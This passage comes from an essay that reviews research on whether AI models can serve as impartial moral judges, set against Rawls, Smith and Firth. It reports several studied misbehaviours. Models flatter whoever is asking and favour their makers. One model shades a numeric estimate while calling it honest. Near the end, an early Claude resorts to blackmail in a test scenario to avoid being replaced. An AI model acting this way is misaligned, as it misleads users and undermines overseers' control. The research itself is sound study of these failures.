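Its disinterestedness is conditional too. Giubilini and Savulescu say that it would favour nobody "unless specifically instructed to do so". If the trumpet player tells it to put his practice first, it will look for the rule that gives him the most practice. A lawyer with no interest of her own in a boundary dispute may likewise argue for only one side. Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to install filters that stop the software from advising anyone to kill or steal, but these filters would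 not block a request to favour the trumpet.

They also hope surprising advice will make people reconsider their principles. A user who asks for utilitarian advice and learns that she should give away most of her income may decide to give more, or conclude that she is not a utilitarian after all.

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object that people do not have one stable set of values for the software to record. Someone who watches the video of George Floyd's murder may come to care much more about racial equality, while her adviser still uses the values she gave it earlier. An adviser could partly meet this objection by asking her again. Liu and colleagues also point out that the filters favour some moral principles over others. A filter against racial discrimination, for example, could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses. This is the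 more serious problem for anyone who wants a neutral judge, because the people who write the filters may have interests and prejudices even if the software has none.

### Neuman's view from everywhere

The adviser was a proposal for software that did not yet exist. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) makes a bolder suggestion about language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots. Developers train these models to predict text and usually then to follow instructions. Neuman observes that a language model has no inherited wealth, skin colour, citizenship or childhood, and that it loses nothing when taxes rise. Yet it has learned from the writing of people in many social positions. Neuman suggests that a model might approach impartiality by combining identities, where Rawls tried to reach it by removing them, and calls this a "view from everywhere".

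Neuman thinks a language model might come closer to Rawls's imagined chooser than any human could, since a rich person cannot forget a lifetime of being rich. The comparison is slightly misleading, because Rawls's parties have a great deal at stake, whereas a language model has nothing to lose with or without the veil. In that respect it is more like Smith's bystander or Firth's observer.

Neuman announces data on human and model judgments in the abstract but reports none in the paper, so the view from everywhere is still a hypothesis. The paper does describe some good ways to test it, which the three farmers can illustrate. A researcher could show a model the harvests under Plan A and Plan B and ask it to choose in four conditions: with no assigned identity, as the first farmer, as one of the farmers without knowing which, and with an equal chance of being each farmer. If the model chose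 Plan A only as the first farmer, its choice would depend on the identity it was assigned. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether it distinguishes Rawls's veil from Harsanyi's.

Researchers could also swap the identities of the people in a case and keep everything else the same. Neuman suggests inventing groups, called the Orins, Belans and Taves, and giving each a size, an income and a level of health. If a model's decision changed when familiar labels such as "Christian" and "Muslim" replaced the invented ones, the model would be reacting to associations with those labels. In a harder test, researchers would describe a society in which the historically dominant group is now the worst off, and see whether the model still helps the group that people usually regard as disadvantaged.

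A model could pass all these tests for reasons that have little to do with justice. It might be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions, or producing the language of fairness that its developers rewarded. It has probably also learned from many discussions of Rawls and may recognise the answer he would want. Neuman therefore recommends comparing models before and after developers train them to follow instructions.

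### Siding with the person who asks

A model has no property or family, which protects it from the kind of bias that affected the chair on the top floor. But a disinterested judge must also have no attachment to either party, and the person who describes a quarrel to a chatbot is usually one of the parties.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, gave eight models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had blamed the writer of each post. On average, the models cleared the writer in 42% of cases, and individual models ranged from 18% to 65%. One writer had found no bins in a park and had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, called the intention to clean up "commendable". The forum can be wrong, so the models may have been right to clear some of these writers.

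Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, relied less on the crowd by presenting each conflict from both sides. They asked four current models to judge 1,000 conflicts, each told once by each party, and to say whether the person telling the story was at fault. How partial a model is depends partly on how the user reaches it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through the programming interface for developers, but in only 43.0% on the public chat page. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both parties more often on the chat page, by 24.2 percentage points.

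Two people telling the same story choose different details, so a model might find neither at fault because each left out the worst part. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ruled this out. They wrote 60 disputes, including one between flatmates about leaving dishes to soak overnight, and always gave the model both accounts in full. They changed only which account they labelled as the user's and which came first.

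Both models they tested favoured the user. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B did so in all 60 disputes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them, but its average shift was large enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 against a position into odds of 100 to 1 in its favour. This is close to the exchange of identities that Neuman proposed, and it is the clearest evidence that a model with no stake can still favour one side. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the results of Klem and Peters suggest that newer ones do the same.

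Models may judge conduct differently when replying to the person responsible for it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' replies to users with the models' independent evaluations of the same actions, and found that the replies shifted towards agreement or taking no position. A model that can produce a less flattering judgment may therefore not give it to the user.

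In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training and found that most of this deference appeared before preference training, the stage in which people's preferences between answers shape the model. Many researchers blame that stage because people tend to like agreement. On a set of social questions, the model OLMo 3 scored 52.9% after learning to predict text, 83.9% after learning from example conversations and 87.9% after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of examples may matter more than users' taste for flattery.

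### Machine-written text and the maker's reputation

A model may also have to judge its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight models that ranked answers to medical questions. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places, and a grading rubric did not remove the bias. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it slightly, by 0.094 places. The bias more likely comes from each model favoring the kind of answer it would write than from it favoring answers because they are its own, since naming the models should then have increased the bias.

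*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) supports this explanation. It reanalyses an earlier study in which models favoured text by language models, and reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. The general preference for model-written text would still disadvantage a job applicant who wrote her own letter and is competing with people who used a chatbot.

A model's name does affect an AI judge's grades in some settings. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled with an Anthropic model's name than to those labelled with an OpenAI model's. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. When the researchers asked for fair ratings, the bias disappeared in Claude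 Code but not in Codex.

The companies that make these models have a stake in what the models say about them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies. The researchers found no evidence of this in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

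Finke and Casper measured partiality on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model is entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the others. The xAI models scored 0.15. The top of the scale is a poor benchmark for that score, because a model anywhere near 1 would be too obviously biased to use. In one reply, a DeepSeek model denied that DeepSeek should be regulated more because it had allegedly harvested OpenAI's data improperly, and pointed out that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own data collection. Finke and Casper leave open whether any company intended this partiality.

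Users would find such a bias hard to notice. Betley and colleagues tested models with prompts in which a user mentioned a possible investment and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose the influence. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

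Firth's ban on particular interests helps to distinguish these cases. An interest is particular if describing it requires a proper name or a word such as "I". Leniency towards Anthropic because it is Anthropic requires a proper name, and favouring whoever is talking "to me" requires a pronoun. Either bias would disqualify a model as Firth's observer, even though the model gains nothing from it. A taste for a certain style of prose can be described without names or pronouns, so a judge with that taste can be disinterested and still treat the job applicant unfairly.

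### Whose morality the model has learned

An impartial judge's moral views should not match those of one group too closely. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate the wrongness of 116 short scenes, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions of liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly, a pattern that researchers associate with American liberals. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, and larger models differed more from the human average.

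The models' distance from average American opinion is evidence that they do not represent everyone equally. It does not prove that they are wrong, because average opinion is not a standard of justice. Neuman gives a reason to expect unequal representation, which is that affluent and educated people write and preserve more text, much of it in English, while poor people often appear only in descriptions by outsiders.

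The training text is probably not the whole explanation, because models from different companies differ. Kirgis could not tell which stage of training was responsible. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of 14 models, half of them trained to follow instructions. It found that models learn to distinguish kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, while learning to predict text, and that later training alters part of this structure. Both the people who wrote the text and the company that trained the model can therefore influence its verdicts. The bystander who thinks tenants should come last for water has the same problem, since she has no stake in the irrigation budget but has absorbed the valley's prejudice.

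### Foul smells and expert opinion

Giubilini and Savulescu expected their AI adviser to be consistent because it would have no moods. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant descriptions of something pleasant, such as a picnic, or unpleasant, such as a foul smell, before moral questions. After the unpleasant descriptions, the small model Llama-3.2-3B became over 30% less likely to choose the right action in easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

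Much of that drop came from adding any passage at all, since even pleasant ones made this model choose worse. Unpleasant passages still had more effect than neutral ones. They generally made the smaller models judge other people's conduct more harshly, but GPT-4.1's judgments of other people did not change significantly. Although a model cannot smell anything, text about a smell can affect its verdict much as a real smell might affect a person's, so having no emotions does not by itself make a judge's verdicts dispassionate.

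Testing how a judge responds to pressure from other people is different, because a good judge should sometimes change her mind. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models factual and moral questions, then asked again while claiming that experts or most people favoured one answer. Sometimes they pushed the model towards the answer the test counted as correct, and sometimes away from it. The table gives the results for their strongest wording.

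| Model | Gave up a correct factual answer | Corrected a wrong factual answer | Gave up a correct moral answer | Corrected a wrong moral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4% | 48.3% | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.3% | 20.8% | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| Average of all nine | 31.8% | 40.2% | 37.1% | 36.8% |

The models followed helpful pressure more often than misleading pressure on factual questions, but followed both at almost the same rate on moral questions. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models could not distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

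That conclusion is doubtful. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers agreed with the test's only 50.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. If a model's answers are unrelated to the test's, helpful and misleading pressure both simply contradict its first answer, so we should expect equal rates. The experiment does show how easily some models abandon a moral answer without being given a reason. GPT-4o did so about one time in seven, and GPT-4o-mini about two times in three.

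*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) warns against treating every change of answer as giving in, especially in dilemmas where both options are defensible. A model's written reasoning can help to show why its answer changed. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found cases in which models stopped reasoning about fairness or consequences and justified a choice by saying that the user wanted it. It also found that DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes raised the possibility that the prompt was testing whether it could be influenced. Models that recognise a test may behave differently when they advise real people.

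### Asking a copy that does not know

Telling a model to be fair does not reliably make it fair. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to favour the user, it favoured the user's opponent instead. They also gave models 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and asked the models to answer as if they did not know the person's race and gender. On average, this instruction moved the answers further from the ones the same models gave when that information really was missing.

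People are also bad at ignoring what they know, but a model, unlike a person, can remove the details it should ignore, send the case to a fresh copy of itself and read the copy's answer. Christian and Mazor tried this with the 60 disputes, replacing "my side" and "their side" with random letters. Both models mostly accepted the copy's verdict, and their favouritism fell sharply.

GPT-4.1 still accepted the verdict more often when it favoured the user (83% of the time) than when it did not (76%). Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly partial, since they had an impartial answer in front of them. A simple improvement would be to let the copy decide. This would work like the screen at an orchestra audition, which hides the player but does not change the judges' tastes. The copy has been through the same training, so it would bring the same moral outlook to the case.

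A copy like this judges a dispute between other people without knowing who they are, whereas Rawls's parties choose principles for a society they will have to live in.

### Agents and their leanings

Neuman accepts that models may seem impartial only because they have no lasting stakes, and that this could change as they become agents, systems that use tools and pursue goals over long periods. An agent that manages a company's customer support cannot finish its work if the company replaces it, so it may act to protect its position without feeling fear. Neuman distinguishes such self-protection from writing as though the agent wanted to survive, and from valuing its own existence, which no test of behaviour can establish. If agents become interested parties, the choosers in a new original position must not know whether they will be human or artificial.

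*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model has an interest in its own preservation. Each model gets the same performance figures and recommends whether to replace a system already in use. It is assigned the role of that system, of the proposed replacement, or no role at all. If its recommendation changes with its role, the figures cannot explain the change. Even then, the model might only be imitating what a threatened employee would say.

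An agent can also favour an outcome from which it gains nothing, as a pacifist does when he works slowly in an arms factory. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is evidence of a leaning, a tendency to favour one kind of outcome over another, but not of a personal interest, since the money was for somebody else. If a model favours a recipient only because of the good the money would do, it does not even have a particular interest in Firth's sense.

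A leaning towards one outcome can also distort a plain estimate. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to charity if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one case, the estimate had to be below 40 million for the charity to receive the money. In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered the figure through 48 million and 41 million to 36 million, repeatedly describing the estimate as honest. Only the user, who had asked for an accurate number, was worse off.

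A human judge who owns shares in a company can withdraw from a case about it, because she and everyone else can find out that she owns them. Nobody can look up a model's leanings the same way. Betley and colleagues detected the leaning in the giraffe estimates by moving the good cause to the other side of the threshold and comparing the answers.

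## Whether an AI system has the imagination these ideals require

Even a model with no leanings would have to find out what a harvest of 2 means to the third farmer. People who say an AI system cannot understand him may mean that it cannot work out what he feels or wants. They may mean that it can, but that the knowledge never becomes vivid enough to change its verdict. Or they may mean that it feels nothing about his situation.

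People, too, can have some of these abilities without the others. A loan officer may know that a refusal will upset a customer and think no more about it. She may picture him telling his wife, and offer a smaller loan because the bank's rules require her to consider hardship. Or picturing this may make her feel some of his dread. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes identifying what matters morally in a case from having any concern for others. It holds that if moral competence requires such concern, current models lack it.

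| | Infer what someone feels or wants | Represent it vividly enough to change the verdict | Be moved by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's parties | At most in general terms | No | No |
| Rawls's parties, on Okin's reading | Yes | Yes | No |
| Firth's observer | Yes | Yes | Must react, perhaps without emotion |
| Smith's spectator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rawls's ideal requires the least imagination from a machine, because his parties compare shares of liberties and income. A machine without emotions seems to meet Firth's demand for a dispassionate judge better than any person could. Liu (2023) argues in *On Moral AIs* that lacking emotions would not make it a better reasoner, since it can still absorb human prejudices. Smith's ideal requires the most imagination, because his spectator approves of a feeling by coming to share it.

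### An argument from absent feeling

A follower of Smith could argue against an artificial spectator like this:

1. To judge a person's feeling, Smith's spectator imagines being in that person's situation and compares what he would feel there with what the person feels.
2. A system that feels nothing has no reaction of its own to compare.
3. AI systems feel nothing.
4. An AI system can therefore only report what people say they feel.

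Smith thought we usually approve of other people's feelings by sharing them, but he allowed an exception. In what he called conditional sympathy, a passer-by can approve of a stranger's grief by applying a general rule, while feeling hardly anything herself. But she learned the rule from her own earlier sympathy, whereas a language model learned it from other people's writing.

One objection to step 2 is that a system might predict a reaction that it does not have. If wrongness resembles redness, as in Harman's comparison, a machine might detect it without feeling anything, just as a paint shop can match colours with an instrument that has no experience of colour. Harman adds that a moral spectator does not have to perceive the act, since a full enough description will do. A system that knows the world only through text is therefore not excluded just because it cannot perceive the act.

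A model is difficult to calibrate because it has to predict how an informed and unconnected bystander would react, and nobody can supply that imaginary person's verdicts as training data. Predicting how real people would react is a different task. A model could correctly predict that most people would panic in a burning theatre, but that wouldn't show whether panic was fitting. In the valley where tenants come last for water, an accurate prediction of the neighbours' feelings would reproduce their prejudice.

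Models predict ordinary people well in some respects. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 equalled or beat people on some tests of understanding what others think. Moral judgments seem harder to predict. People are most likely to want a judge when they disagree among themselves, and *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) cites evidence that models' judgments match people's much less closely in those cases.

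### Emotion concepts inside a model

Step 3 is harder to test, but researchers can look for something inside a model that functions partly as a feeling does. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity that they could measure while the model processed other text, or strengthen artificially.

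In one test, a user said he felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user was as cheerful as before. Smith's onlookers pity a man who has lost his reason, even though he laughs, and here too the response followed the situation rather than the feeling expressed. This counts against step 4 because, although the model learned from people's writing that overdoses are frightening, it applied that knowledge where nobody had expressed fear.

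The model also represents the speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. Smith's spectator needs a similar separation to compare his own feeling with the sufferer's. But he starts from his own, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same vectors for the assistant's emotions as for those of the user and characters in stories. This might help a model avoid the mistake of the nephew in the care-home garden, since it has no life of its own to project onto his aunt. It could still project the typical life in its training text.

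These vectors affect what the model does. In a simulated company, an early version of the model played an AI assistant that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening "calm" lowered it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

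Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even that name goes too far. They do not think emotion requires a body or conscious feeling, and they accept that a crowd can be afraid. But when a person or a crowd is afraid, attention stays narrowed and decisions stay faster until the fear passes. They argue that Claude's vectors change what it writes without reorganizing how it works, so the model has learned concepts of emotions but does not have emotions.

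Their standard is sensible, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure attention or speed, so the objection rests largely on how such models are built. Some of the transcripts suggest a wider effect. With the "angry" vector turned up high, the model told the whole company about the executive's affair instead of using the secret against him. But the researchers had caused that anger themselves, and they found no good evidence of an emotional state that persists through a conversation. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words.

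*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. A representation that tracked the system's own history, in ways that the emotion concepts in its training text could not fully explain, would be better evidence that an emotion was the model's own. Sofroniew and colleagues report one suggestive case, in which the "desperate" vector rose during a long coding session when Claude noticed how much of its text allowance it had used with the work unfinished. This concerned the model's own circumstances, but it could have learned the same reaction from novels about deadlines. So nobody has shown whether step 3 is true.

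Even if something does move a model, it may judge worse as a result. One user told Claude that their paintings predicted disasters and that they were now scared to paint. Claude normally suggested testing this by painting something specific and dated and sealing it in front of a witness. It praised the user's "extraordinary intuition" and called the paintings a gift when the "loving" vector was strengthened, and rejected the belief more bluntly when that vector was weakened. Across similar conversations, strengthening "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and weakening them made it harsher.

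The people who moved Sheri up the waiting list made a similar mistake. A reader might well rate the reply about the gift the most empathetic of the three, so high empathy ratings would not show that a model was a good judge.

### Joy, remorse and a pedigree puppy

A model must also give the feelings it recognizes the right weight. Saim and Jiang added an emotion to each of 4,678 contested situations from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. In one, the narrator buys a pedigree puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable the conduct was, from 1 to 7.

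The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, a woman may reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she cheated on him. The last column of the table shows how often an added emotion made a model rate the unreasonable claims in a group above the reasonable ones.

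| | Change in rating, pleasant emotion | Change in rating, unpleasant emotion | Groups reversed (pleasant / unpleasant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Four human raters | +0.20 | +0.25 | Not tested |

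The reversals are plainly errors, because all four claims in a group carried the same emotion. The changes in the first two columns are harder to assess. Smith's spectator judges conduct partly by the feeling behind it, so a father who joyfully cuts his teenage daughter off from the internet is open to criticism he would avoid if he did it sadly. A pleasant feeling should therefore sometimes count against a person, but Qwen-3-8B usually counted it in the person's favor. Remorse generally made models more lenient, which is consistent with Smith's account.

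Saim and Jiang conclude that people's judgments do not shift systematically the way models' do, but four raters judging 100 situations are too few to establish this. Saim and Jiang also leave open whether GPT-5.1 is steady because it weighs emotions well or because it barely detects them.

A related experiment shows why a changed verdict needs careful interpretation. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) strengthened a pattern that 14 models use to mark something as a moral matter. When the models then had to judge something without being told which standard to apply, they judged everything more harshly, including things unrelated to morality. The pattern had mostly carried a negative tone. If a description of the third farmer's hungry children made a model condemn Plan A, the model might have grasped what hunger is like, or the sad words might have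 made it judge any plan they accompanied more harshly. Attaching the same description to Plan B would help distinguish these explanations.

### Noticing what matters in a case

The arbitrator's mistake about the burial ground shows that a judge cannot imagine a loss she has not noticed, however much feeling she has. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice such facts. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 and a group of ordinary people read short moral cases, listed the features that mattered, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

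On 12 cases from published research, no model did worse than people on any of these tasks. The estimates imply that GPT-4o's list of relevant features would beat the human list about 58% of the time. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases with less morally loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these cases, three models did worse than people at finding the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list would win about 41% of comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 45% and DeepSeek's 47%. The other three models did about as well as people.

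All six models are old by now, and their answers were compared with the best of several human answers to each case, which is a higher standard than the average person sets. The new cases contained more clutter than the old ones, and the models could not have seen them in training, so either difference might explain the decline.

Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, but the 586 people who compared the answers did not prefer the philosophers' answers to those of ordinary people. Perhaps expertise does not help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the assessors could not recognize it. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that people find models' moral justifications at least as good as those of professional ethicists, but this would mean little if readers cannot tell an expert's answer from a layperson's.

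In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Nearly all used cases in which the author had already picked out the morally relevant facts for the model. Twenty-three tested in some way whether models could tell which facts mattered, and only one gave models raw information to sort through.

Only three papers tested whether a model can recognise when it needs more information. If a test states that the trumpet player's neighbour works nights, the model is spared the harder task of working out that it should ask about this. Kilov and colleagues did test this skill, and on the new cases Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at identifying what further information it needed, but worse at identifying which of the given facts mattered.

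Snoswell and colleagues also argue that models' moral understanding is much better than their behavior. Many psychopathic people show a similar gap. In a model, the gap suggests that it can infer what matters without being moved by it, and that tests of whether it can make this inference provide little evidence of whether it is moved.

### Speaking as the third farmer

A user can also ask a model to answer as the third farmer would. Neuman distinguishes three levels at which it might succeed. At the lowest, it uses his vocabulary, mentioning topsoil and the price of diesel. At the next, it gives the answers that people like him give on average in surveys. At the highest, it reproduces the structure of his judgments, including the tradeoffs he would make. Its answers would match his on how much of a good year he would give up to avoid a terrible one, and on whether he would yield to the first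 farmer if she needed the money for her mother's care.

Neuman thinks that only the highest level would justify treating such a persona as a serious simulation of how someone in that position reasons. To test for it, researchers would give the same dilemmas to real people and to models assigned matching identities, then compare how much people within each group disagree, how confident they are, what reasons they give and how their answers change when they have something to lose. The most revealing identities combine traits that suggest different answers, such as being poor and conservative or religious and progressive. If a model answers for a poor conservative as it would for any conservative, it is relying on a stereotype.

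The evidence Neuman cites does not reach this level. In 2023, Gabriel Simmons found that models told to be liberal or conservative produced justifications using the moral themes associated with that side, which shows a command of vocabulary. The same year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with opinion surveys and found that the answers reflected some groups' views better than others', but this finding concerns average attitudes.

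Yu and colleagues come closer, because they also strengthened the internal patterns they had found for different moral concerns in their 14 models. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily in the expected direction. Answers about personal values and political ideology also shifted, in line with the links psychologists find in people, who tend to be more conservative if they value loyalty and authority. The models have therefore learned how some attitudes are related, as well as the attitudes themselves.

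But Yu and colleagues did not ask models to take on the identities of real people and compare their choices, so their experiment does not reach Neuman's highest level. They also cite earlier work in which models' answers varied too little and were only weakly connected with one another. A simulated village whose tenants all agreed about the water would fail Neuman's test, even if each tenant's opinion was typical.

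Neuman adds that even an accurate simulation would not excuse a government from consulting the people its decisions affect. The third farmer needs to be able to correct the model if it misrepresents him, and he has a right to be heard even if it doesn't.

### Learning from approval

Some of Smith's readers would object to an artificial spectator even if it passed all these tests, because it had never lived among people who approve and disapprove of it, as Smith thought a conscience requires. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* develops this objection by arguing that people learn to sympathize face to face, from a hesitation in someone's voice or averted eyes, and get better at it through their own effort. It gives the example of its author fumbling to tell a four-year-old why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two. An AI system could give a more polished explanation, but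 both parent and child learn from the parent's attempt.

Cosmos Institute is mainly worried about people who hand their moral decisions to AI. The argument is strong there, because nobody can develop a conscience by letting a machine judge for them. It is a weaker reason to think the machine's verdict would be wrong. A person may need years of practice to judge a quarrel well, but it does not follow that everything that judges well must have learned the same way.

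A defender of AI could add that models do learn from approval during preference training. A model keeps its trained habits when nobody is rating its answers, like Smith's child when its parents are out of the room. Some developers also have a model criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles, which faintly resembles Smith's man who divides himself into judge and judged.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. After the training, patterns for exuberance and spite were less active just before it replied, and patterns for quieter states such as brooding were more active. When replying to a lonely user who had stopped talking to most people and preferred the model's company, the earlier version said it was honoured by the user's trust before raising any concern, while the later version said at once that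 it was worried. This change resembles the way Smith's sufferer learns to lower his passion to a level that onlookers can share.

However, Smith's sufferer has to learn how much feeling each situation warrants. The change in Claude was nearly the same for ordinary questions as for distressing ones, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two. Training seems to have lowered its emotional tone in general without teaching it much about which occasions call for grief.

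The comparison also fails at the step that mattered most to Smith, when a child who has learned to want praise starts wanting to deserve it. Neuman observes that training a model to please its raters aligns it with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice". The models that side with whoever is asking behave as if they had learned only to seek praise. People are prone to this too, but unlike models and raters, they change places. They judge others as well as being judged, and they find out what it is like to suffer an injury and have nobody share their resentment.

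Raters are also closer to Smith's "man without" than to his impartial spectator. They see an answer on a screen, often know little about the case and are not affected by the result. A rater can easily tell that a reply to the third farmer sounds cold, but she is much less likely to notice that it is wrong about how much water he needs.
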